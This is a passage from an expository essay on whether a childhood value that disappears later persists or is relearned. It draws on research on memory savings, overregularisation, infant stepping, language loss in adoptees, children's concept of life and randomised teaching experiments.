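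It is also unclear whether what lasted was a value. East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to think that social conditions determine what becomes of a person. Anyone who believes this has a reason to want help from the state, whatever their values. East Germans may therefore have kept a belief about how society works, and their preference for state help may have followed from it.

Most of those surveyed were adults by 1990, but the youngest had lived under communism only as children and young adolescents. Depending on the question, the gap between East and West was 3 to 11 percentage points among people born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier. A childhood under communism thus seems to have had a much smaller effect than a longer life under it. But the youngest group also had the most time in the new system while still forming their views, and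 they had grown up in the last years of the old one. Age at reunification, birth cohort and years spent under communism all vary together, so the survey cannot separate their effects.

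## If a value vanishes and returns, was it ever lost?

The comparisons so far concern values that people seem to have kept, at least in part. Even a visible gap doesn't show that a value was lost. Suppose the girl steps carefully over beetles at five, stamps on them at seven and steps over them again at nine, while a friend never stamps on one. We can't conclude from this that the girl lost her concern and learned it again, or that her friend kept hers.

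The girl's concern can vanish from her behaviour while its memory trace remains. Rugg and Renoult, in *The cognitive neuroscience of memory representations*, distinguish an active memory, which can affect what someone says or does, from a trace that stays inactive until a cue reactivates it. At seven, the girl may be stamping to impress a cousin while the trace is still intact.

Her friend, by contrast, may have relearned her concern without any gap. If her mother began teaching her to pity animals at six, the new concern could have been in place before she lost the old idea of life at seven, and the first concern with it. But a new trace does not always mean relearning. Rugg and Renoult explain that recalling a memory can store it again, so that the trace is much newer than the event. If values work the same way, the state behind the friend's concern at eleven might date from last week,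 when she rescued a snail. Her value would still have persisted if the older state helped to produce the newer one.

No published study seems to have tested whether a value leaves a trace in a child who loses it and later regains it. But researchers who study language, movement and memory have often had to decide whether something that came back had really been lost.

### Went, goed, went

Many English-speaking children say "went", later sometimes say "goed", and eventually say only "went" again. Psychologists call this U-shaped development, because performance starts well, declines and recovers. "Goed" is an overregularisation, an error in which the child gives an irregular verb the regular ending.

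One explanation is that the newly discovered rule replaces "went", so the child has to learn the word again. Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990) argue instead in *Overregularization* that "went" stays in memory, but a young child can't always retrieve it. When she can't, she uses the rule.

If the rule drove the word out, a child should say "goed" nearly every time until she relearned "went". The final version of the study, *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), analysed 11,521 irregular past tenses in the recorded speech of 83 children and found a median error rate of only 2.5 per cent.

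A boy called Adam did get worse at irregular past tenses he had known, but only slightly. He produced 424 correct ones before his first error. His error rate over the whole record was 1.8 per cent, and if it had been constant, the chance of such a run would have been about (1 − 0.018)^424, which is less than one in a thousand. He had also used the correct form of 15 of the 23 verbs he later got wrong.

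Other details suggest that retrieval was failing. Abe, whose psychologist father recorded him for years, often used the right and wrong forms of the same verb in one recording session. In those sessions, an adult had said the bare verb (such as "come") before 10.4 per cent of his errors but only 4.4 per cent of his correct forms. The difference is only just statistically significant, but it fits the idea that hearing "come" makes "comed" easier to produce. Children often correct their own overregularisations, and Marcus and colleagues knew of no report of a child changing a correct form to a wrong one. Even adults make many such errors when experimenters hurry them.

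*More overregularizations after all* (2000) disputes part of this. It argues that most children's overall error rates would be low even if they treated "goed" as a genuine alternative to "went", and it finds substantial periods of overregularisation in Abe, Adam and a girl called Sarah. An average over many verbs and several years can hide a few months of frequent errors on one verb. But a child who says "went" even half the time hasn't lost the word. New learning may still contribute to the recovery, because children keep hearing "went", and they make fewer errors on verbs whose past tense their parents use often.

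The size of the gap also depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Marcus and colleagues describe an experiment in which five- and six-year-olds completed sentences about what somebody did yesterday and overregularised 49 per cent of the time. In a large sample of first-graders' speech, the rate was 2.8 per cent. The experiment gave children the bare verb just before they answered, which probably encouraged the error. A researcher who asks the girl about beetles while her cousin is laughing at them may likewise record a lapse caused largely by the situation.

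### Stepping in a tank of water

Newborns make stepping movements when someone holds them upright. The stepping usually disappears at about two months, and the child learns to walk many months later. Researchers once thought that the maturing cortex suppressed a reflex. In 1984, Esther Thelen and colleagues proposed that the babies' legs had become too heavy, because babies put on fat faster than muscle. Thelen had already noticed that babies who no longer stepped still made much the same movements when they kicked while lying on their backs.

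*Effects of support surface and optic flow on step-like movements* (Anderson, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2016) describes the three experiments that made this explanation popular. In the first, babies who gained more weight between two and four weeks of age tended to step less at four weeks. In the second, Thelen's team added weights to the legs of four-week-olds, who then stepped less. In the third, they held babies in a tank of water, which made their legs easier to lift, and the babies stepped more. Nobody had taught them anything in the meantime, so they must still have been able to step.

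Later work casts doubt on the idea that heavy legs stop babies from stepping, but not on the conclusion that the ability persists. Two-month-olds step more when held in the air than when their feet touch a surface, although their legs weigh the same. Anderson and colleagues found the same in nine older babies who could not yet crawl. Most of these babies pushed both legs stiffly against the floor and seemed to freeze, which may have prevented stepping. Nine babies who could crawl stepped equally often in both conditions. Researchers can therefore show that an ability is still there before they know what prevents babies from using it.

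It is less clear whether newborn stepping survives in walking. Adolph and Robinson, in *Motor Development*, point out that newborns can't balance or support their own weight, and sometimes step with one foot while dragging the other. But part of the muscle control seems to carry over. *Evolutionary and Developmental Modules* reports that newborns' leg muscles follow two basic patterns of activity during stepping, and that toddlers taking their first independent steps show the same two plus two new ones. *Functional symmetrization of neuromotor modules during locomotor development in human infants*, which measured 11 infants at four stages of supported and independent walking, describes the early patterns as changing continuously into the mature ones. A value could also persist in part, with an early disposition surviving inside a larger one that is mostly new.

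Adolph and Robinson suggest testing whether an early behaviour is necessary for a later one by preventing the early one and seeing whether the later one still develops. Some babies never crawl and still walk normally, so walking doesn't require crawling. But babbling appears to be necessary for communicative sounds, because infants who couldn't vocalise while they had a breathing tube in their throat didn't produce such sounds once doctors removed it. Nobody would deliberately prevent a child from caring about animals, but researchers could look for children who didn't care about them at five. If these children care as much at eleven as the others, the later concern doesn't require the early one, though the early concern could still have produced the later one in the children who had it.

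Thelen's method has a more serious limitation when applied to values. Newborns step without having learned to, so the water revealed an inborn ability rather than a trace of past learning. If the cousin goes home and the girl immediately stops stamping on beetles, this would show that something in her still favoured sparing them, but that something could be inborn distress at their struggling rather than a learned value.

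### Faster the second time

A trace may be too weak to affect behaviour even under ideal conditions. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found a way to detect such traces in his own memory. He learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and learned them again. If he needed fewer attempts the second time, something must have remained, whether or not he could remember the list. Psychologists call the reduction savings and usually express it as a share of the original effort:

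savings = (first attempts − second attempts) / first attempts.

Someone who needs 20 attempts at first and 12 later has savings of 40 per cent.

People may also learn faster the second time because they have become better at learning lists, so the experiment needs new material for comparison. MacLeod's *The Six R's of Remembering* describes a study that used such a control and also changed the language. Participants learned to connect numbers with English or French words, such as 27 with *maison*. Weeks later, when they had forgotten many of the pairs, they learned a second list. Some pairs were the same as before, some were translated (27 now went with *house*), and some combined an old number with an unrelated new word. Compared with the new pairs, the forgotten pairs showed savings, which were as large for translated pairs as for identical ones, so participants had evidently retained the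 meaning rather than the particular word.

This is encouraging for anyone who thinks a value could survive a change in the concepts that express it. But *maison* and *house* express the same concept, so translating between them is a much smaller change than the one Carey describes, in which the old concept of life has no exact counterpart among the new ones.

A savings test on the girl would need controls. Comparing how fast she learns to care about animals at nine with how fast she did at three would be useless, because nine-year-olds learn most things faster. The test could instead compare it with how fast she learns, also at nine, to care about something new, such as old buildings. But animals may be easier to care about than buildings, so the test also needs children who never cared about either. The table shows a possible result, measured in lessons needed.

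| Child's history | Animals | Old buildings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once cared about animals | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Never cared about animals | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The first group has an extra advantage of four lessons with animals. Neither general learning ability nor the appeal animals have for everyone can explain it. Inborn differences still could, because children who are more upset by animal suffering would be more likely to care about animals at three and quicker to learn to care about them at nine.

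### Languages that adopted children forgot

International adoption is a more natural test of savings. A child adopted from Korea by a Dutch family usually stops hearing Korean altogether, so her new surroundings can't reteach it. According to The Conversation's *When adopted children forget their birth language*, children usually forget the language within months, even if they moved as late as age nine.

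Pallier and colleagues (2003) found no sign of remaining Korean in young adults in France who had been adopted from Korea between the ages of three and nine. The adoptees could not pick out Korean sentences among sentences in other languages, and their brains responded to Korean much as those of native French speakers did. Pallier's group suggested that losing the first language might allow the brain's language network to reset and learn the second one as a native speaker would.

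Pierce and colleagues (2014) reached a different result with girls aged nine to seventeen in Canada. One group had been adopted from China as infants and spoke only French, according to The Independent's *Unconscious languages*. The study compared them with girls fluent in Chinese and French and with girls who had never learned Chinese. *The Notion of the Native Speaker Put to the Test* reports that the adopted girls had lost contact with Chinese at 12.8 months on average. But when they listened for differences in Chinese tones, their brain activity resembled that of the bilingual girls.

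A brain response doesn't show that the trace has any practical effect. In *Early development of abstract language knowledge*, Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017) tested for one by training 29 Dutch adults adopted from Korea and 29 Dutch controls of similar age and education. Korean has three versions of the consonant *t* that Dutch speakers find hard to tell apart. In 13 sessions over ten to twelve days, both groups heard invented words and had to identify the consonant. The groups were equally poor at this before training, but the adoptees improved faster, especially in the first half of the training.

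Several details of the study make other explanations unlikely. The two groups did equally well at judging whether pairs of sounds from various languages were the same, so the adoptees weren't simply better listeners. Half of the control group were siblings or partners of adoptees, which makes a difference in motivation less likely. About half of each group had briefly visited Korea, so those visits are unlikely to explain the difference. People adopted before six months of age benefited as much as those adopted after seventeen months, although those adopted earlier had never spoken Korean.

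The same study provides weaker evidence that the adoptees' pronunciation also improved more than the controls'. After the speakers' training, Korean listeners identified the adoptees' consonants more accurately than the controls'. But when Choi and colleagues treated each speaker as one case, the groups did not differ significantly. Other Korean listeners would therefore probably hear the same advantage in these 58 speakers, but it is unclear whether other adoptees would show it.

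Differences in method could reconcile these findings with Pallier's. Understanding whole sentences requires words and grammar, whereas Pierce and Choi tested particular sounds. Pallier's group also tested adoptees without retraining them, and before retraining, Choi's adoptees would have seemed to retain nothing too. Choi and colleagues cite a similar result in children adopted from India, who outperformed controls only after a short training session. Testing too late can also hide the effect. Korean adoptees who had studied Korean for about two years were no better at hearing its sounds than their classmates, who had presumably caught up.

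*Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees* found no sign that a surviving first language gets in the way of the second, although Pallier's idea of a reset might suggest that it would. People whose brains responded more strongly to the tones of the birth language also responded more strongly to the vowels of the adopted one. Since this was true in every group, it may partly reflect general differences in how strongly people's brains respond to sound. But a child could evidently keep a trace of an old value without it visibly conflicting with her new ones.

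The adoption studies show that a trace can last for thirty years with almost no outside support. They don't show that the trace accounts for much of what a person can do later, since the adoptees still spoke far worse Korean than native speakers after training. The girl might have a trace of her early concern and still owe most of her later concern to her mother.

### Teaching a part and testing the rest

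Savings have a general weakness as evidence because the researcher reteaches the thing that is supposed to have survived. It would be more convincing if reteaching one part of what was lost brought back another part that nobody mentioned.

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained an artificial neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections. Each connection had a slowly changing strength for lasting knowledge and a fast-changing one that soon faded. The network learned a set of associations, which later learning blurred. When Hinton and Plaut retrained it on only a few of the old associations, the others improved too, because the fast-changing strengths temporarily cancelled the changes that had blurred them.

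A much smaller network with ordinary connections can show why. Suppose it should output 1 for item A and −1 for item B. Its output is p + s for A and q + s for B, where p and q are the strengths of separate connections and s is the strength of a connection both items use. The network has learned p = 1, q = −1 and s = 0, so both outputs are right. Learning something else then lowers s to −0.6, which makes both outputs 0.6 too low.

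Now the network relearns A alone. It must raise p + s by 0.6, and the usual learning rule adds 0.3 to each. A is right again, and B has improved because it also uses s. A new network, with all strengths at zero, responds quite differently to the same training.

| Network | Answer to A | Answer to B | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once knew both, now partly forgotten | 0.4 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| The same network after relearning A | 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 |
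| New network | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New network after learning A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Relearning A halves the error on B in the network that had learned both items before, but training the new network on A increases its error on B. In the first network, both errors came from the same damaged connection, so repairing it for A also helps B. In the new network, nothing connects the correct answers to A and B, so training on A pushes the answer to B in the wrong direction.

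The example is convenient because forgetting damages only the shared connection. If forgetting instead changes p, q and s by independent random amounts of similar size, relearning A still reduces the squared error on B by a quarter on average, though B gets worse in some cases. If A and B share no connections, relearning A does not improve B. The test can therefore miss a trace that the network stores separately.

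Stone, Hunkin and Hornby (2001), in *Predicting spontaneous recovery of memory*, looked for the effect in people. Their participants learned where the letters were on a rearranged keyboard and then partly forgot. After practising some of the letters again, they were also better at finding letters they had not practised. The positions were arbitrary, so knowing one letter's position gives almost no information about another's. Relearning some positions might still help a little, because it leaves fewer possible places for the remaining letters. A comparison with people learning the same letters for the first time would show how much this helps. Researchers have since used the same kind of test on language models.

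Choi and colleagues' adoption study contains something similar. The training covered only the three versions of *t*, but the recordings also included the corresponding versions of *p* and *k*. Korean listeners identified the adoptees' untrained consonants more accurately than the controls'. But all three sets follow the same pattern, so a learner who has understood it for *t* can apply it to *p* and *k*. The comparison with the controls matters because they could do this too. The adoptees were ahead on *k* only after training, as one would expect if the training had revived something, but they were already ahead on *p* in the first recording.

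A girl who learns to pity hedgehogs may extend the lesson to beetles by herself, so the return of her more peculiar attachments would be better evidence that a value persisted. Suppose that at five she protested when anyone picked daisies or moved snails, but didn't mind about dandelions and slugs. Her friend felt the opposite, and someone recorded both girls' preferences at the time. By seven, both have stopped caring. They then attend the same lessons about hedgehogs, which never mention flowers, snails or slugs. If the first girl starts protecting daisies again and her friend starts protecting dandelions, the content of the lessons can't explain the difference.

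To score the test, the researcher could ask each girl about five things from her own list and five from her friend's. Suppose a girl cares about one thing on each list before the lessons, and afterwards about four on her own and two on her friend's. General inference should raise both numbers about equally, so the additional gain of two on her own list may be a sign of a trace. A single pair of girls would prove nothing, but the same pattern in a hundred pairs would be hard to dismiss.

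Even then, the girl may have a lasting taste for daisies, which the lessons encouraged her to act on. Researchers could rule this out only if the things each child first came to care about had been determined at random. Or she may remember that she used to save snails and want to be that girl again. In that case, a belief about herself would have survived from early childhood and helped restore the value, even if the value itself had not survived.

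A negative result would be just as hard to interpret. Marcus and colleagues mention a finding that showing people some of the words they have memorised from a category can make it harder to recall the others, so reteaching part of what was learned may suppress the rest. The lesson may also fail to activate a trace that still exists. For example, explaining what a hedgehog's body needs to stay alive may do little to revive a concern the girl formed when she thought being alive meant moving by itself.

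## Could the value still be attached to the old concept?

The girl may still have her old concept of life, with her concern still attached to it, and merely use it less often. In most of the histories considered so far, the new concept replaced the old one.

Shtulman and Lombrozo call the survival of the old concept beside the new one coexistence. They point out that the leading theories of conceptual change, including Carey's, assume the old concept disappears. In one experiment they describe, a wooden box appeared to damage a stamp after a magic spell. All the adults who watched said it was an illusion, yet a third refused to put their driving licence in the box, and two-thirds refused to put in their passport. They lost nothing by refusing, so they may just have been cautious. Still, they acted on a different idea from the one they stated, and the girl might be similarly divided about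 the wind.

### Fish, coral and the sun

In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked 65 college students to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. For half of the statements, such as "Fish are alive" and "Rocks are alive", science and the theories children form by themselves give the same answer. The two disagree on the other half, the conflict items. "The sun is alive" is true only on the childhood theory, and "Coral is alive" only on the scientific one. If learning science had erased the old theory, the conflict items should have been no harder than the rest.

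Students were less accurate and slower on the conflict items in all ten subjects, although the difference in speed was statistically significant in only eight. The table shows four of the subjects. Physiology includes the statements about what is alive.

| Subject | Correct, no conflict | Correct, conflict | Extra time for conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 0.52 s |
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 s |
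| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 s |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 s |

The delay remained when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, so it doesn't come just from students who never learned the science. The version they published in 2012 tested 150 students, according to Scientific American.

If old theories faded with disuse, values attached to them might fade too. Shtulman and Valcarcel tested for fading by comparing topics where people usually change their theory before the age of ten with topics where they change it later, if at all. Conflict reduced accuracy by 19 percentage points in the early topics and 23 in the late ones, which suggests a little fading. The timing is less clear. They report a delay of 375 milliseconds in the early topics and 507 in the late ones, but their averages for the individual topics give only about 300 milliseconds for the late ones.

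Goldberg (2001), in *Does Adult Category Verification Reflect Child-like Concepts?*, had already tested the concept of life by itself, in three experiments with about thirty students each. The students took over 50 milliseconds longer to accept plants as living things than to accept animals, and were almost 10 per cent less accurate for plants. They also had trouble rejecting natural things that move, such as oceans and blizzards. Goldberg matched the lists for word frequency and length, so unfamiliar words probably don't explain these results.

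Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009), in *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, repeated the test with university biology professors. The professors had less trouble with plants than students did, but still more than they had with animals. Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology* reports that the professors were not much better than undergraduates on non-living things such as clouds and rivers. Few people use the scientific concept of life more than biologists do, so if practice could remove the old concept, it should have removed theirs.

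### A second concept or a poor example?

These delays don't prove that adults have two concepts of life. An adult with only one may hesitate over an oak because it seems a poor example of a living thing, just as people hesitate over whether a penguin is a bird. Goldberg reaches a similar conclusion, describing features that children associate with life as embedded in the adult concept. But poor examples can't explain why students hesitate over whether 1/13 is greater than 1/30, which isn't a question about categories. Shtulman and Lombrozo rely partly on the consistency of these delays across subject areas, though they admit that the evidence is indirect.

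The delays might also come from verbal habit, because people hear "alive" more often with "tiger" than with "mushroom". Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, tested this with 134 students and a new set of statements about life and matter. They measured verbal habit by counting how many of the published documents containing a word such as "oak" also contained "alive". They measured the old theory's influence by having students rate whether each thing moves on its own, has goals and senses its surroundings. The table gives some of the results.

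| Statement | Correct | Response time | Rating (1 to 5) | Documents that also contain "alive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodiles are alive | 100% | 745 ms | 4.8 | 1.4% |
| Oaks are alive | 94% | 912 ms | 3.4 | 0.5% |
| Grass is alive | 88% | 824 ms | 2.8 | 0.5% |
| Fire is alive | 77% | 1,191 ms | 2.2 | 0.6% |
| Tables are alive | 100% | 903 ms | 1.1 | 0.2% |

Across all the statements, the ratings explained 35 per cent of the variation in accuracy and 26 per cent of the variation in speed, while the document counts explained 10 and 5 per cent. Verbal habit therefore seems to matter, but less. Shtulman and Legare acknowledge that the comparison favours the ratings, which came from the same students as the answers, while the documents came from many different writers. The ratings also measure how much a thing resembles an animal, so they would predict the delays equally well if adults had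 a single concept with animals as its best examples.

A third explanation is that the word "alive" is ambiguous. In everyday English it often suggests activity, so a student may hesitate because she is unsure which sense the researcher means. Children have this problem too. Villarroel asked them whether each thing was "a living thing" because earlier research had found that children answer this question better than whether it is "alive". Some answers that seem to show children using an old concept may therefore reflect an old meaning of the word instead.

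Shtulman and Legare reply that scientists show the same delays, and that people trained to prefer the scientific answer become more accurate but still hesitate. This doesn't settle the question, because biologists also speak everyday English. A better reply is that only one of their nine phrases about life used the word "alive". Others, such as "has cells", "has DNA" and "needs nutrients", have no second everyday meaning of this kind.

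### Patients who call the sun alive

Healthy adults usually give the scientific answer in the end. Zaitchik and Solomon, in *Animist thinking in the elderly and in patients with Alzheimer’s disease*, found that most of their patients did not. The patients attributed life to things that act by themselves, such as the sun and fire, and half of them even attributed it to cars and lamps. Much like the girl at five, they defined life by motion, rarely named plants as examples of living things, and judged the wind to be alive, according to Shtulman and Legare's description of the results.

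One interpretation is that the disease weakened the new concept and uncovered the old one, which had been there for seventy years. But many of the healthy elderly people in the study also called the sun or fire alive, so the disease can't be the whole explanation. They may have learned less biology at school than today's students. Calling a lamp alive is also puzzling, because a lamp doesn't move by itself, and a patient who does so may simply be confused.

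Alzheimer's disease also impairs executive function, the abilities people use to hold information in mind and suppress unwanted responses. Shtulman and Lombrozo suggest that a patient with this impairment may attend to a thing's most conspicuous feature, such as its movement. Children with better executive function have more accurate ideas about life, even after researchers control for age and verbal intelligence. The patients may therefore have lost an ability that the scientific concept requires.

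Loss of control is compatible with coexistence, since it would explain why patients no longer suppress an old answer, but it doesn't require it. A patient who notices that the sun moves could conclude that it is alive without drawing on her childhood concept, in which case the disease would have led her to form the same concept a second time. So concepts, like values, may have either persisted or been learned again. To find out which, researchers would need a record of what each patient believed as a child, to check whether her mistakes resemble her own early ones more than other children's.

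### The oak and the wind

If the old concept does survive, Shtulman and Lombrozo think the most likely reason is that it remains useful. They compare it to a language. People who know several languages often return to a weaker one for tasks they first learned in it. Caring about living things could be such a task, since the girl learned it with the old concept, which still covers cats and beetles.

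Her value could then last for decades without ever transferring to the new concept. A trace of it would survive, as persistence requires, but the value would not have adapted. She might also have learned at school that one shouldn't harm trees, and repeat this sincerely when asked. She would then have an old concern that left out trees and a newer rule that covered them, but an interviewer would record a stable concern for living things that had grown to include trees.

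Conflict items can reveal which concept the value is attached to. An oak is alive only under the new concept and the wind only under the old one, while a cat is alive under both and a rock under neither. At thirty, the woman could rate from 0 to 10 how much it would bother her if someone hurt a cat, sawed into an oak, built a machine that permanently stopped the wind, or smashed a rock. She would answer once at leisure and once in a hurry. The conflict score in the table is (cat − oak) + (wind − rock), which is high when her concern follows the old concept.

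| Possible result | Cat | Oak | Wind | Rock | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At leisure | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hurried, concern follows the new concept | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hurried, concern follows the old concept | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Hurried, careless answers | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The cat and the rock are included to detect a general loss of control. If hurrying only made her careless, all four ratings would move towards the middle and the score would not rise. If her concern is still attached to the old concept, the oak's rating should fall and the wind's should rise, while the cat's stays high and the rock's stays low.

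A high score could also occur if her concern has transferred to the new concept but, in her hurry, she fails to recognise that the oak is alive. This would probably have only a small effect, because the students classified oaks correctly 94 per cent of the time, in less than a second on average. If she rated the oak 7 whenever she recognised it as alive and 1 the other 6 per cent of the time, her average would be about 6.6, still far above 3. Researchers could also ask her to classify each thing, and check whether she says that the oak is alive and still doesn't mind the saw.

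Inborn distress is harder to exclude. An oak doesn't cry or struggle, so a woman who reacts by instinct when hurried may care less about it even if no trace of her childhood concept remains. The wind is more informative. It doesn't cry or struggle either, so inborn distress is a poor explanation if she worries about it only when hurried. But her worry is also harder to interpret, because it isn't obvious what would count as hurting the wind, and she may be thinking of the birds that fly in it.

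### Has anyone measured concern in this way?

No published study seems to have used conflict items to test concern or moral judgement under time pressure. The nearest is probably *Individual differences in animacy cognition are reliable and externally valid* (Rissman and Liu, 2025), in which 169 Americans judged on two occasions whether words referred to things that are alive. Rissman and Liu scored how differently each person treated animals and plants. The scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.87, so people differ consistently in how strongly they show this pattern. The scores also predicted attitudes, such as whether humans have a right to extract natural resources. This links the classification of living things to something like a value, but an upbringing that taught respect for nature could produce both.

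An experiment can avoid that problem. In *The Earth is Alive* (2025), adults from American cities watched one of three assigned videos as part of two studies of whether attributing agency (roughly, the capacity to act for oneself) to the Earth affects moral concern. The paper reports that it increases concern for the environment. Agency is close to what "alive" meant to the girl at five, so adults' concern can apparently still respond to something like the old criterion. But this doesn't show that the connection dates from childhood, because an adult could form it while watching a video.

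Moral concern for the environment may also depend on neither the old concept nor the new one. Pizza and Kelemen (2023), in *Are Humans Part of the Natural World?*, asked 189 young adults whether humans belong to nature and how wrong it is to damage the environment. The adults' concept of nature did not predict their moral concern, but their exposure to nature did. Among six- and seven-year-olds, the concept was related to moral concern only in those who also tended to think about ecological relationships.

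Villarroel's results for plants raise the same doubt about the oak. A researcher would need to know whether the girl already cared about the tree at five, when she didn't think it was alive. If she did, her concern for it at thirty wouldn't show that her value had transferred to the new concept, and the test would depend only on the wind.

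## What study could tell persistence from relearning?

Even with good conflict items, researchers would have to wait for each child's idea of life to change by itself, and children whose idea changes early differ from the others in many ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching the new concept to a randomly chosen half of the children. No published study seems to have done this and then tracked a value over time, but several have taught young children a new concept and measured something else.

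### Lessons about the body

In 2003, Slaughter and Lyons taught preschoolers how the organs keep the body going. According to Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev (2016), in *Theories of Development*, the lessons raised the children's scores on an interview about death as much as on one about body parts, although death was not the focus of the teaching. Menendez, Hernandez and Rosengren (2020), in *Children's Emerging Understanding of Death*, add that the taught children better understood what causes death. *Conceptual coherence in the child's theory of mind (1996)* similarly reports that three-year-olds who practised reasoning about desires and perception for two weeks also got better at reasoning about false beliefs.

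A teacher can therefore trigger part of the change Carey describes without explaining what "alive" means. This is useful for studying values, because the teacher can explain what the stomach does without telling children to be kind to anything. But Slaughter and Lyons only tested what the children understood and didn't measure what they cared about.

Such lessons also don't work equally well for everyone. In *Specifying the domain-general resources that contribute to conceptual construction*, Tardiff, Bascandziev and colleagues (2020) say that children start to build the new biology at about five or six and complete it at ten to twelve, and note that years of schooling often fail to bring about a conceptual change. Harvard Magazine describes sessions in which Bascandziev showed young schoolchildren how body parts work together. Those with better executive function also came to understand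 "alive" and "dead" better, although nobody had taught them those concepts. A few lessons will probably start the change in some children and have little effect on others.

### Honest children who learned to lie

Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, measured behaviour. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the procedure. A child hid a candy under one of two cups without the researcher seeing. The researcher then asked where it was and looked under the cup the child pointed to. The child could win the candy only by pointing to the empty cup. Forty-two children aged about three told the truth in all ten rounds.

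The researchers randomly assigned these children to six sessions about beliefs or six sessions about quantities. In the belief training, a child discovered that a pencil box held something other than pencils and had to work out what another person would expect to find in it. Children who had the belief training then lied more than the others, and the difference lasted over a month.

Many of the three-year-olds may have had no value of honesty to lose when they acquired the concept of a false belief. Ding and colleagues describe them as originally unable to lie. A child who doesn't realise that the researcher can be mistaken has no reason to point to the empty cup, however much she wants the candy. Neuroscience News' *Watching Children Learn How to Lie* explains that children typically discover deception first and then have to sort out confusing messages about whether it is wrong.

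To measure honesty as a value, researchers need children who can lie and sometimes choose not to. He and Qin (2023) gave 225 children aged three to eight a game with ten draws of a ball, in which lying could win them more. The children claimed to win 71 per cent of the time, or about two lies each, when they could have claimed to win every time. Unfortunately, the average doesn't show what held them back. If half the draws win by chance, 42 per cent of the children could have lied whenever they lost while the other 58 per cent never lied:

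0.42 × 100% + 0.58 × 50% = 71%.

Some of the second group might have been unable to lie. Even a child who lies in some rounds may tell the truth in others as a tactic. PsyPost's *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission* points out that honesty can be a good move against an opponent who expects a lie.

A new ability can also reveal a value that a child already held. *A counting intervention promotes fair sharing in preschoolers*, a study of 316 children, found that five minutes of counting practice made them share more fairly. Some of the children probably already wanted equal shares and could now count them out, since five minutes of counting is unlikely to have taught them to value fairness.

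A newer experiment shows how hard it is to interpret a training effect that fades. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) taught nine- and ten-year-olds about complicated mental states, such as those involved in a double bluff. The children became more likely than a control group to hide their disappointment at a bad present, but the effect was gone six months later. In general, a difference between groups can disappear because the trained children fall back or because the others catch up. Researchers tracking a value over time would therefore need to look at each group's own scores as well as the gap between them.

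### Two flower beds

A better test needs a value that the children have before the lessons, that depends on the old concept, and that they can act on throughout. The girl's dislike of hurting living things may depend on her idea of life, but parents and schools teach it almost everywhere. Hardly anyone teaches a child to prefer snails to slugs, but that preference doesn't depend on her idea of life. Researchers could avoid both problems by creating a small value that combines the concept with something arbitrary.

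Suppose a school garden has two beds, one with a blue fence and one with a red fence. Both contain snails, moss, a small fountain and some stones. Researchers toss a coin to assign each five-year-old to one bed, and the child spends a term looking after "the living things" in it. Nobody tells her which things are living. If she thinks living things are those that move by themselves, she will look after the snails and the fountain and ignore the moss.

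At every later visit, she gets some stickers and can spend up to five on keeping each thing where it is. The researchers calculate how much more she spends on the living things in her own bed than on the same things in the other bed, then subtract the corresponding difference for stones. Comparing the beds cancels out a general fondness for snails or fountains, and subtracting the stones accounts for possessiveness about "her" bed. Caring less about stickers at eight than at five can't by itself create a preference for one bed.

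The researchers would wait three months to rule out short-lived enthusiasm, and would continue only if the children as a group still spent more on their own beds. They would write down the scoring rule at this point, before anyone could adjust it to fit the results.

The coin toss makes the cause much clearer, because neither genes nor parents affect how a coin lands. In the linear model used earlier, the correlation between the early and later values is a + b·r, where a is the contribution of the early value and r is the correlation between the early value and the later sources. With a coin toss, r starts at zero, so the correlation is just a. But r may not stay at zero, because a child who loves the blue bed may get her mother to talk about it every evening.

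### Early and late lessons

The researchers now divide the children at random again. One half learns about the heart, lungs and stomach at five and a half. The other half learns about machines at that age and gets the lessons about the body at seven and a half. The lessons never mention the garden or kindness. Both ages are reasonable for teaching about the body. Findings described by Medical Xpress (2014) suggest that children can learn systematically about it from the age of five, and Tardiff and colleagues note that the new biology is a central subject of elementary school, so starting at seven and a half isn't unusually late.

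*The Effect of Executive Function on Biological Reasoning in Young Children* (Zaitchik, Iqbal and Carey, 2014) provides suitable tests of the concept. In its interview about life, children explain what it means to be alive and say whether various animals, plants, natural things and artefacts are alive. Scores range from −1 to 19. The paper also includes interviews about death and body parts. Scorers shouldn't know which lessons a child has had.

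Some children in the late group will work out the new concept by themselves, and some in the early group won't learn it. Comparing children who have the concept with those who don't would bring back the problem that random assignment was meant to solve, because executive function affects who learns it. The researchers should compare the groups as they assigned them, even though this dilutes the effect. Suppose that after a year, 60 per cent of the early group and 30 per cent of the late group have the new concept, and that acquiring it lowers a child's score by two stickers. The groups will then differ by only

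(0.60 − 0.30) × 2 = 0.6 stickers.

Dividing 0.6 by 0.30 recovers the effect of two stickers, provided that the lessons affect the score only by changing the concept.

### Visits, parents and a savings test

If visits are evenly spaced, the chance that at least one falls within a gap is the length of the gap divided by the time between visits, up to 100 per cent. Yearly visits would therefore miss half of all six-month gaps. Visits every six months would catch each of these gaps once, but a single low score might only mean that the child was tired. Visits every two months would catch each six-month gap three times, but would still miss half of all one-month gaps. Both groups need the same schedule, because some children in the late group will change their concept early.

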